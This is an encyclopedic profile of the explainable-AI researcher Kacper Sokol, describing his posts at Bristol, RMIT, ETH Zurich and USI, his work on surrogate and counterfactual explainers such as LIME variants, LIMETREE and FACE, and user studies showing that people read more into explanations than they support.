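# Kacper Sokol: career and research in explainable AI

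## Education, research posts and collaborators

Kacper Sokol is a computer scientist who works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which aims to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. He studied at the University of Bristol, then held research posts in Melbourne and Zurich. By the summer of 2026 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, Switzerland. Most of his work concerns predictive models, which take in the facts of a case and return a category or a number, and he is particularly interested in their use in medicine.

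The problem he works on comes up in ordinary settings, such as when a bank uses a model to assess a loan application and the model rejects it. The model may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody at the bank can tell from them why it rejected the application. The applicant wants to know why, and perhaps what to change before applying again. Researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee. Here that is the applicant, but it could also be the loan officer, a regulator or the engineer who built the model, and they would not all want the same explanation.

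One option is to use an ante-hoc interpretable model, whose designers have constrained its form so that people can inspect it directly. Suppose a short decision tree refuses anyone who earns under £25,000 and has missed two payments in the past year. The loan officer can then read the exact rule that the model applies. The other option is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that a post-hoc method only approximates the model, so its output is not guaranteed to reflect what the model really does. The distinction between the two options is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*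 that even a transparent model may need further processing before anyone can get a suitable explanation from it.

Two kinds of post-hoc explanation recur throughout Sokol's research. One is the surrogate explainer, a simple model that imitates the complex one, often only near a single prediction. To explain the applicant's refusal, such a method generates many slightly altered applications, collects the bank model's decision on each, and fits a small model to the results, which serves as the explanation. LIME, a widely used tool, works this way. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original model. The surrogate usually operates on an interpretable representation, which translates the raw data into parts a person can recognise, such as "income below £25,000" instead of an exact figure, or regions of a photograph instead of pixels.

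The second kind, a counterfactual explanation, describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with £3,000 more in annual income. This explains very little about how the model works, but it does suggest something the applicant could do, provided that a person can make the change (an applicant cannot become ten years younger).

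### Bristol

Sokol took both of his degrees at the University of Bristol. He first completed a Master of Engineering (MEng) in mathematics and computer science, a course combining undergraduate and master's study. He then did a doctorate in computer science under Peter Flach, a professor of artificial intelligence, and received it on 23 March 2021, according to the university's *Dr Kacper Sokol* page. His thesis, *Towards Intelligible and Robust Surrogate Explainers: A Decision Tree Perspective*, is about building surrogates out of decision trees.

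By then he had been publishing since 2016, and he also held several research jobs at the university. *Machine Learning Explainability*, the slides for a course he taught in February 2023, lists three of them at rising grades. He was a research assistant on REFrAMe, a European project on how to reuse a trained model when the conditions of its use change, for instance when one type of error comes to matter more than it did during training. He was then a research associate on human-centred AI, in collaboration with the defence and electronics company Thales. Finally, he was a senior research associate on TAILOR, an EU network of research centres for trustworthy AI that tries to combine machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation.

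The dataset of collaborators differs slightly in *Kacper Sokol*, his staff profile at ADM+S, the Australian centre that later employed him. The profile omits Thales and adds SPHERE, a Bristol-led project that fitted homes with sensors to monitor residents' health. The two lists don't conflict, since neither is presented as complete.

In the same years, Sokol designed and was lead developer of FAT Forensics, an open-source Python toolkit for checking the fairness, accountability and transparency of models. He also wrote interactive training materials on explainability with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on AI and data. He was also a visiting researcher with the machine-learning group at the University of Tartu in Estonia.

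### Melbourne, Zurich and Lugano

By May 2022 Sokol had moved to RMIT University in Melbourne as a research fellow in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). This is a national centre, funded by the Australian Research Council, where computer scientists work alongside lawyers and social scientists. Storey (2022), in *AI and Humanity Research Cluster at UC Berkeley*, announced that Sokol would be a visiting fellow at Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing that summer. The other three fellows from ADM+S were Jake Goldenfein of Melbourne Law School and Christopher O'Neill and Thao Phan of Monash University. The topic was what people mean by "the human" when they talk about human-centred AI.

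Sokol then moved to ETH Zurich, joining the Medical Data Science group under Julia Vogt between late March and June 2023. On 27 March, Nickels (2023), in *Dr Kacper Sokol visits Università della Svizzera italiana to deliver new course*, still described him as a research fellow at RMIT. In June, he and Vogt published their paper on ante-hoc interpretability from a shared affiliation. He stayed at ETH for at least two years. He attended a seminar as an ETH researcher in January 2025, and the paper with Fackler and Vogt, from June 2025, gives his ETH address.

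He later moved to USI in Lugano, where the People-Centered Computing Lab lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Faculty of Informatics, with publications up to 2026. He had earlier been a visiting researcher in USI's Ubiquitous Computing Research Group, under Marc Langheinrich. In 2022 the two presented BayCon, a method for generating counterfactual explanations, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vienna. On his People-Centered Computing Lab staff page, *Kacper Sokol*, he writes that he is "especially interested" in applications within medicine, the same interest that took him to Zurich.

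Bristol currently lists Sokol as an honorary research fellow, ADM+S as an affiliate "from the Medical Data Science group at ETH Zurich", and USI as a postdoc. These titles are mostly compatible, because universities commonly give honorary and affiliate status to former staff who keep collaborating, and a person can hold several such titles alongside a paid post elsewhere. Sokol was already using the Bristol title in February 2023, when his salaried job was in Melbourne. The ADM+S and USI pages do differ on whether he works at ETH or USI, most likely because ADM+S wrote its page while he was in Zurich and has not updated it. The USI profile is the better guide because its publication list is more recent.

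### Collaborators

Flach is Sokol's longest-standing collaborator. They have kept writing together since Sokol's doctorate, and the University of Bristol's research portal lists joint journal articles from September 2024, on interpretable representations, and February 2025, on a surrogate method called LIMETREE. They have also worked together on *Simply Logical*, Flach's textbook on logic programming, which now has an interactive online edition. Raúl Santos-Rodríguez, another machine-learning researcher at Bristol, has co-written research on counterfactual explanations with Sokol, and the two have organised events together since 2020. Rafael Poyiadzi, also at Bristol, led one of the best-known papers Sokol co-wrote, about counterfactuals that a person could feasibly act on.

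In his Australian post, Sokol gained a new group of collaborators and began working on studies with human participants. Edward Small and Yueqing Xuan were doctoral students, and Danula Hettiachchi studies how people interact with computers. With Sokol, they wrote *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023), which investigates how people perceive the basic components of AI explanations. Mark Sanderson, an RMIT professor who works mainly on information retrieval, joined the same four for *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), another study with human participants. Jeffrey Chan and Flora Salim, both computer scientists, worked with Small and Sokol on algorithmic research.

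Sokol's collaborations with people from his Bristol and Melbourne years continued after he left RMIT. A paper on counterfactual explanations from November 2025, more than two years after he left, has Small as its first author and includes Sokol, Chan, Salim and Santos-Rodríguez. The publications on his USI profile also cover subjects other than explanation, including several on fairness in predictive models and three, from 2025 and 2026, on how recommender systems learn from items that users did not choose.

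In Zurich his main co-author was Vogt. They wrote the 2023 paper on ante-hoc interpretability and then *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), on how researchers should test explanation methods. James Fackler, a physician at the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine in Baltimore with appointments in critical care and paediatrics, joined them for the 2025 paper on clinical reasoning, which uses sepsis in children as its running example. According to its contribution statement, Sokol conceived the paper, wrote the first draft and obtained the funding, while Fackler and Vogt supervised, reviewed and edited. The argument is therefore best read as Sokol's own, checked by a practising specialist.

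### Teaching, meetings and funding

On 18 September 2020 Sokol ran a tutorial, *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*, with Flach, Santos-Rodríguez and Alexander Hepburn. Its theme was that an explanation tool is made of separate parts, which users should choose and adjust for the task. He later built a course on this idea and taught it to postgraduates at USI in February 2023, in ten sessions over two weeks, each with a lecture, a supervised lab and an open office hour. The course has since become an elective in the university's doctoral programme. USI's *Machine Learning Explainability*, the course description, warns that LIME and its close relative SHAP make explanations easy to generate, but that the results can mislead when they come from a generic tool and the reader lacks the technical or practical context. Students either build a set of explanation tools for a model of their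 choice or take an existing method apart and work out how each component changes the explanation.

He was also involved in the first workshop on Multimodal, Affective and Interactive Explainable AI (MAI-XAI), held alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Santiago de Compostela on 19 October 2024. His publications include the workshop's proceedings.

The largest event Sokol has organised so far is a seminar on medical AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long research meetings in computer science. He organised it with Santos-Rodríguez, Vogt and the Regensburg researcher Sven Wellmann. It ran from 26 to 31 January 2025 and brought together clinicians, academics and people from start-ups, with 22 participants listed, including Fackler. The organisers' starting point, described in Schloss Dagstuhl's *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical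 Decision Support Systems*, was that prototypes of medical AI are everywhere but many remain research tools. Before a system can be used to treat patients, it has to go through clinical trials and medical-device certification, which is a long and complex process.

Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research gave the keynote, on ante-hoc interpretable models, which according to the organisers prompted many of the week's later discussions. Clinicians described which decision-support systems had helped them and which had not, and start-up founders talked about the regulatory hurdles they had faced. One working group discussed how to evaluate clinical AI and monitor it after deployment. Another discussed how to choose clinical problems that merit an AI tool, and how doctors and such tools interact. The meeting produced a list of open problems and a set of contacts, as Dagstuhl seminars are meant to, but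 no certification procedure.

The Swiss Hasler Foundation, which supports research in information and communication technology, partly funded the Zurich work. Its grant 23082 paid for the 2024 paper on evaluation and the 2025 paper on clinical reasoning.

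## Algorithms and software tested by computation

Sokol's doctoral thesis addressed a problem with surrogate explainers. Two surrogates can explain the same prediction differently because the result depends on settings that the person receiving the explanation never sees. Sokol looked for the settings responsible, then built surrogates from decision trees, which avoid part of the problem. He has since worked on counterfactual explanations and fairness. In nearly all of this research, he and his co-authors ran their methods on existing datasets and scored the output numerically.

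### Taking LIME apart

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. To explain why a model refused a loan, it goes through three steps:

1. It sets up an interpretable representation. It divides the possible values of each number in the application, such as income, into ranges. It can then describe any application as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means "in the same range as this applicant" and 0 means "in some other range".
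2. It samples data near the case. It generates many random rows of ones and zeros, turns each back into a complete application, and records the model's probability of refusal.
3. It fits a simple model, a weighted sum, that predicts this probability from the ones and zeros. Samples closer to the applicant count for more. The weight on each feature serves as its importance.

For a photograph, the features are segments of the image, and a 0 means LIME paints over the segment. For a text, the features are words, and a 0 means LIME deletes the word.

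*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), short for "build LIME yourself", treats each of these steps as a replaceable part. It argues that LIME is only one possible combination, and that users should choose parts to suit the task. Using a decision tree in the third step, for example, gives rules instead of a list of weights.

Taking LIME apart also showed why its explanations of tabular data vary from run to run, a problem other researchers had noticed but not explained. In the second step, a 0 for income means only that the income is in some other range, so LIME has to pick a figure at random. The bLIMEy paper recommends reversing the order for tables, sampling complete applications first and then converting them into ranges. The sampling method then has to keep the samples close to the applicant's case, because the ones and zeros no longer do. Some randomness remains either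 way. Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable, but according to *LIMEtree* (2020), an early version of a paper discussed below, this gives only an "illusion of stability".

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) tested how well LIME hides parts of an image. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME fills a segment with its average colour instead of removing it. In one photograph, the classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. When Sokol and Flach covered all but one of the segments with their average colours, the probability was still 77%, so the covering had hidden very little. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9%.

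The colour also changed the explanation. In the same photograph, LIME's two most important segments had weights of 0.409 and 0.326 with average colours. Using black changed the weights to 0.299 and 0.332, which reversed their order. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested that the snow in the background was important to the prediction. But the average colour of snow is off-white, so a covered patch still looks like snow, and using average colours is a poor test of the snow's effect.

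To see whether the problem was general, Sokol and Flach divided each of 100 photographs into between 5 and 40 segments and tried eight ways of colouring them. Average colours consistently hid the least, and the gap grew as the segments got smaller. The single colours performed about equally well. Sokol and Flach concluded that explainers should avoid average colours.

Tabular data have a different problem. The ones and zeros put all the other ranges together, so for an applicant with a middling income, they do not distinguish poorer people from richer ones. The weights also depend on how many samples happen to fall in each range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only features are income and missed payments. The bank's model gives a 0.9 probability of refusal when both are in the applicant's range, 0.8 when only income is, and 0.6 when only missed payments are. A linear surrogate without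 a constant term chooses the weights θ₁ (income) and θ₂ (missed payments) that minimise

n₁₁(θ₁ + θ₂ − 0.9)² + n₁₀(θ₁ − 0.8)² + n₀₁(θ₂ − 0.6)²

where each n is the number of samples of that kind. If the three numbers are equal, the weights are 0.63 for income and 0.43 for missed payments, so income looks more important. With eight times as many samples of the third kind, the weights are 0.56 and 0.57, and missed payments come out slightly ahead. The bank's model is the same in both cases. Sokol and Flach derived the general formula and warned that someone could manipulate explanations this way.

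They recommended decision trees for tabular data instead. A tree places its cut-off points where the predictions change, whereas LIME normally uses quartiles, which split the data into four equal parts. On four public datasets, trees produced far fewer groups than quartiles did, and the groups were similarly uniform. On Boston house prices, for example, a tree with 80 groups beat a quartile division with 441. The comparison favoured the trees because they were fitted using the outcomes and scored on the same data. Still, a surrogate is meant to follow a model's predictions, so a method that takes them into account is the sensible choice.

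### One tree for several classes

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, or possible answer. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) uses a photograph of a dog and a ball to show why this is awkward. The model's top three answers are tennis ball (99.28%), golden retriever (0.67%) and Labrador retriever (0.04%). LIME lists the important segments for each answer, but the three lists make it hard to see how the model distinguishes the two breeds.

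LIMETREE fits one multi-output regression tree, in which every leaf holds an estimate for each class. A small tree for this photograph first splits on whether the ball is visible. If it is not, the two breeds are about equally likely, and the tree next splits on whether the dog's face is visible.

A leaf's estimates are the averages of the model's outputs for the samples in that leaf. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leaf contains two samples, and the model's probabilities for three classes are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the other. The leaf's estimates are then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which sum to one. Estimates from separately fitted linear surrogates may not sum to one, because each surrogate may use different features or a different random sample. For the same case, they might be 0.75, 0.35 and −0.02, which sum to 1.08 and include a negative probability. If the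 tree covers only the top three of a thousand classes, its estimates will normally sum to less than one. The paper says that the sum can also exceed one and suggests rescaling, but simple averages of probabilities cannot sum to more than one.

Since every explanation comes from the same tree, the explanations should be consistent. They include rules, importance scores, answers to "what if" questions and counterfactuals. For instance, a user can ask what would have to change for the model to predict "golden retriever" with the ball still in view. LIMETREE's counterfactual covers three segments, including one that contains the dog's face, and the model then gives golden retriever 54%. This correctly describes the model's behaviour, but most people would not find it easy to understand.

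Sokol and Flach tested two ways to make the tree match the model exactly. The first overwrites each leaf with the model's actual output for one representative sample, so explanations read from the tree's structure are exact. The second grows a complete tree with a leaf for every combination of features. This makes every explanation exact, but the number of leaves doubles with each feature, so eight segments require 256 leaves.

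They compared these versions with LIME, their only baseline, on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. The error is a weighted average of the squared differences between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities, so lower is better. The table shows it for the top three classes together, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | LIME | Tree at two-thirds depth | Tree with overwritten leaves | Complete tree |
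|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 6.91 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wine (table) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 58.0 | 0.8 |
| Forest Covertypes (table) | 6.2 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.7 |

The ordinary tree had between a third and a ninth of LIME's error. The zeros are expected, because a complete tree stores the model's output for every possible version of the covered image. This does not work for tabular data, where one row of ones and zeros corresponds to many different cases. Overwriting the leaves was a mistake there because it replaced a good average with the output for a single case.

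The comparison of complexity is less convincing. Sokol and Flach say the first tree has two thirds of LIME's complexity, because they measure its depth as a share of the maximum and count LIME as 100%. But with eight segments, a tree five levels deep can have 32 leaves, each with three estimates, while LIME has eight weights per class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a bigger surrogate.

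The LIMETREE paper's contribution statement credits Sokol with the idea, the method, the software, the experiments and the first draft. Flach supervised the work, edited the paper and obtained the funding, and Alexander Hepburn and Santos-Rodríguez helped with the code.

### Counterfactuals and how to reach them

The usual way to generate a counterfactual is to find the smallest change that gives the desired result. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argued in *FACE* that this can produce useless advice, because the change may lead to a combination of circumstances that nobody has or that the person cannot realistically reach. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant may be told that doubling their salary would be enough, when they would first have to gain new skills.

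FACE looks for a route through cases that actually exist. It treats each case in the data as a point and links the points that are close together. It also estimates the density around each link, meaning how common similar cases are. In the paper's experiments, the cost of a link was

distance × −log(density at the midpoint)

so links through sparse regions are expensive. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route to a case that the model accepts with enough confidence. For example, a direct step of length 1 through a region with density 0.05 costs 3.0. A detour four times as long through a region with density 0.5 costs only 2.8, so FACE prefers the detour. Users can also rule out links, such as any that would make a person younger or require a divorce.

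The evidence for FACE in the original paper is thin. Poyiadzi and colleagues showed that it behaved as intended on an artificial dataset and on pictures of handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of real images. They left testing on real data that change over time to future work. Such tests matter because a dataset usually records each person once, so it can show that people exist at every point along a route but not that anyone has moved along it.

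In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Small, Clark and colleagues noted that FACE also needs access to the whole dataset, which is a privacy concern, and can leave out people with unusual circumstances because they have no close neighbours. Small led the project, and Sokol was one of seven authors. Their method, LocalFACE, moves step by step through nearby cases until it finds one with the desired result. It then builds a small graph of the cases in between and finds the best route through it.

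They applied LocalFACE to a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, using records of 1,870 patients from Bristol Royal Infirmary and 7,592 from the American database MIMIC-III. The order of the steps can matter. For example, a patient may need both to reach higher oxygen levels and to come off supplementary oxygen, and one change may be easier to make before the other. LocalFACE searched only the 50 nearest records at each step, which limits how much data it needs, although the graph still consists of real patients' records. The routes describe changes in a patient's condition rather than treatments, so a doctor would have to work out how to bring those changes about.

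Often there are several good routes, and the first step along one can close off another. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, who contributed equally, give the example of a loan applicant who could either take a full-time job or go back into education. They call the set of all such routes the explanatory multiverse, and they propose a measure called opportunity potential to compare them. It is the share of the route to one counterfactual that also brings the person closer to another. If a and b are the changes needed to reach the two counterfactuals in a straight line, it is

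(a · b) / (a · a), limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose plan a raises income by four units, and plan b raises income by three and reduces debt by three. The result is 12/16, or 0.75, so the applicant can complete three quarters of plan a before it stops helping with plan b.

Their software, FACELIFT, takes the closest few counterfactuals in a FACE-style graph and selects the one with the highest opportunity potential. On a German credit dataset it scored 0.61, compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for three other methods, and it also scored highest on two other tabular datasets and three image datasets. It scored higher partly because it selects for this measure, while the other methods look for the nearest counterfactual. Sokol and colleagues also spaced out the alternatives for the other methods but not for FACELIFT, which probably widened the gap. They call the extra distance to FACELIFT's counterfactuals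 small, and it was small compared with FACE, at about 11% on the German data. But FACELIFT's counterfactuals were more than twice as far away as those of the nearest method, which could mean a lot more work for the applicant.

All of these methods assume that people carry out the plan exactly. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) points out that research on multi-step plans has largely ignored imperfect execution, which can easily make a plan fail. For example, someone who needs to earn £3,000 more may manage only £2,500.

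In 2025 Sokol and Eyke Hüllermeier, a specialist in uncertainty in machine learning, published a position paper, *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*. It covers aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, as when similar borrowers sometimes repay and sometimes default, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Sokol and Hüllermeier argue that reliable estimates of both could provide a common foundation for counterfactual methods, which currently use different criteria. FACE already takes a similar approach by avoiding sparse regions and low-confidence predictions.

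### Fairness and FAT Forensics

Sokol's fairness research with Small, Chan and Salim addresses how correcting a model to treat groups equally can make it treat similar individuals differently. A model satisfies equalised odds if its error rates are the same for each group, such as men and women. One way to achieve this is to decide some cases by lottery, giving everyone whose score is between two thresholds the same fixed chance of approval. Two people with almost identical scores can then have very different chances if a threshold lies between them. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, presented at the fairness conference FAccT in 2024, Small, Sokol and colleagues replace this sudden jump in the chance of approval with a continuous curve and limit its steepness. Their main result is that this treats similar people similarly while keeping the groups' error rates equal and preserving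 the model's predictive power.

FAT Forensics, the Python toolkit that Sokol designed, implements the modular approach of bLIMEy. Users can combine its separate functions for sampling data, building representations and fitting surrogates into their own explainers, or use them to recreate LIME. Sokol, Santos-Rodríguez and Flach first described the toolkit in 2019. They published a paper on it in the *Journal of Open Source Software* in 2020 with Hepburn, Poyiadzi and Matthew Clifford. Sokol also used it in his own research, including the occlusion experiments on photographs.

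The toolkit comes with a guide that explains how to build surrogates for tabular data and discusses the pros and cons of each part. Readers can rerun the bLIMEy experiments in a web browser. In 2022, Sokol and his co-presenters published the materials from their 2020 tutorial in the *Journal of Open Source Education*.

In the bLIMEy paper, Sokol and his co-authors planned to develop measures of surrogate quality that would reduce the need for user studies. They criticised these studies for lacking an agreed objective and often involving confirmation bias. Computation is well suited to checking whether a surrogate matches its model, whether a second run gives the same explanation, and whether a counterfactual resembles real cases. But it cannot determine whether people understand the result, since even a tree with no error could confuse readers if it had 256 leaves.

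## Experiments on how people read explanations

At Bristol, Sokol's early tests of explanations on people were small and informal. He did the larger experiments with colleagues at RMIT. Their main finding is that people often understand what an explanation shows but then draw further conclusions it does not support.

### Glass-Box

In *Glass-Box* (2018), Sokol and Flach described a device that answers spoken or typed questions about a model's decision. They built it from a Google hobby kit for voice assistants. The model was a decision tree that rated people in a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. Users scanned a printed card to play one of ten loan applicants, and could change details such as the applicant's age before asking about the decision.

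When a user asked "Why?", Glass-Box gave the shortest counterfactual it could find. Users could exclude a feature, such as income, from the answer by asking why "despite" that feature, or include it by asking why "given" that feature. They could also propose their own change with "What if?". When they asked whether the decision was fair, the device looked for a counterfactual that involved a protected characteristic, such as gender, and reported unfair treatment if it found one.

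In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argued from this experience that people should be able to control the content of an explanation. Other interactive tools let users switch between charts or explore them, but not change what the explanation is about. With Glass-Box, a loan applicant who cannot change jobs can exclude employment and ask for another way to get the loan.

Sokol and Flach had planned a questionnaire at the 2018 conference to compare Glass-Box's counterfactuals with a view of the decision tree itself, but in 2020 they reported informal feedback from six AI experts at the conference and 11 visitors to a local research festival. All 17 had shown an interest in the device beforehand, so they were probably a friendly audience. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the personalised explanations, unlike the default one, told them what they wanted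 to know. Some found the voice slow or unnatural and switched to text. The most common worry was being unable to argue with the system or convince it that it was wrong. The feedback does not show whether Glass-Box helped people understand the model better.

The demonstrations showed some problems. People tended to apply one applicant's explanation to other, similar applicants, which is not valid. Each counterfactual also reveals a threshold in the tree, so someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the model. The engineering took so much effort that Sokol and Flach recommended "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person acts as the interface. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that static explanations are still more common than interactive ones.

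Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study of their tree-based surrogates, reported in *LIMEtree*. Unpaid volunteers looked at a picture divided into three segments, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. They answered questions using LIME's explanation and using a surrogate tree, in random order, and got 25% more right with the tree. But a tree for three segments has at most eight leaves, so the result doesn't show that people could read the much larger trees in the computational tests.

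### Reading too much into an explanation

*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) is a plan for a user study, with no participants or results. Small and colleagues proposed measuring comprehension, confidence (how sure people are that they have understood) and contentment (how reliable and informative they find the explanation). Comprehension includes knowing what an explanation leaves out. In one example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused their loan because of their income of €42,000. The applicant then judges whether income was the strongest factor by answering "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know".

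Xuan, Small and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in a 2023 preprint, *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* The journal version, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2025. Both report the same 200 participants and results, so they count as one experiment.

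The participants were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, whom the team recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 79% said that they knew little or nothing about machine-learning algorithms. The team trained two models on a diabetes dataset and presented them as predicting a person's risk of four different diseases. One was a logistic regression, which adds up seven weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. The other was a decision tree that used three. The team assigned 101 people to the regression and 99 to the tree. Everyone saw four types of explanation, in random order and each for a different patient:

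- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- Decision boundary: a map of how one patient's prediction changes with two measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), while the rest stay the same.
- Counterfactual: a single sentence, which the team generated with FACE.
- Model structure: the regression's equation and weights, or a diagram of the tree.

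Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and the explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For instance, they could see from the decision boundary map whether raising the patient's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the prediction. They could not tell whether glucose and BMI were the most influential measurements, because the map showed only those two.

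| Explanation | Correct when it contained the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. Someone guessing at random would get 33% right, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance when the explanation didn't contain the answer. For example, they saw a long bar for BMI and concluded that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk. That may well be true, but the bar's length shows only the size of the effect, not its direction.

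Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand mislead more, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the gap between the two columns. Only the counterfactual stood out in the second column, and the differences among the other three were too small to be statistically reliable. Each explanation also had only one pair of statements, and some pairs may have been harder than others. The pattern also did not hold from person to person, since people who did well on the first kind of statement did about as well as anyone else on the second.

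Some of the errors may come from the quiz format, because people expect quiz statements to be true or false. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average. They picked it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than random at recognising when it applied. The experiment also left out the "don't know" option that was in the 2023 plan, so some people who chose "cannot infer" may have been unsure. If so, even the low scores overstate how well participants understood the explanations.

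Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 72 when the explanation contained the answer and 67 when it did not, a small drop compared with the drop in accuracy. For feature importance and model structure, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who saw that they could not. Participants with more education did better on both kinds of statement. When the explanation contained the answer, those with a technical background scored 2.74 out of 4 and the others scored 2.46.

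Participants found the decision boundary and feature importance easier to understand than the counterfactuals and the full model structure. They were least satisfied with the level of detail in the counterfactuals, although researchers often praise these for being brief and simple. The full model structure didn't satisfy them either, even though it showed everything about the model.

### Adding a second explanation

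Listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm most readers. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. For example, a patient who sees a chart showing that cholesterol contributed most to their predicted risk of a heart attack might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise are the main causes of the prediction, but the chart corrects this.

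To choose a pair, a designer lists what the first explanation contains and what people tend to infer from it wrongly. The second should add something new, may be more general or more detailed, and should repeat little. It also needs enough in common with the first for people to connect them. The proposal expresses this as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is what it adds. The shared amount should be low but not zero. Decision rules overlap too much with a counterfactual, since both give the feature values that determine the output. A chart of the model's overall priorities has too little in common with a counterfactual, which concerns one person. A chart of what contributed to that person's prediction is a better match.

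These formulas cannot yet be used as measurements. Information theory defines H exactly in terms of probabilities, but here H depends on things like the number of features and the length of the explanation, with no rule for combining them. Xuan and colleagues did not calculate any values or test any pairs, either on people or by computation, and they left user studies to future work.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed that a second explanation may not be enough. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a chart of what contributed to it, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if one feature changed and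 the others stayed the same. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most to the current score, which the curves do not show. Seven made a similar mistake with the counterfactual, which shows the smallest set of changes that would alter the outcome, not which features are most important.

The interviewers then displayed all three explanations side by side, so every answer was available. People often still used their favourite explanation for every question. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the contribution chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves could be used that way. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the misreadings either, because it never told people why the original explanation could not answer their question.

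The team therefore built a chatbot that first explains this limit and then shows an explanation that does have the answer. A large language model interprets the questions and words the replies, while conventional software calculates the explanations. The 316 participants in an online experiment each saw either contribution charts or ICE curves. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that only explained the limits, and a third had the full version. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people recognised this.

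| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, scores on the four questions where "cannot tell" was the wrong answer rose by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. People may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, because the explanation on screen could not answer more than three quarters of the questions they asked the chatbots, but that habit alone would have lowered these scores. Extra practice may account for some of the improvement, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10.

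No group in the online experiment got a complementary explanation without a statement of the limits. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because it had not worked reliably in the nine interviews. The experiment therefore supports using the two together but does not measure how much a complementary explanation helps on its own.

### Crowd workers and experts

These studies tested people on decisions that did not affect them. In the 200-person experiment, participants spent about three minutes on each explanation and had no chance to learn from mistakes. The team chose models simple enough for every explanation to be accurate, so any misunderstanding had to come from how people read the explanation. But many real systems use post-hoc explanations that may be wrong, which adds another source of error.

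An independent experiment also found that explanations can make people's judgements worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers tried to guess which wrong label a model had given. Showing them visual explanations of the model's output reduced their accuracy by roughly 10%. This experiment tested what people could work out about the model's errors rather than whether they saw the limits of an explanation.

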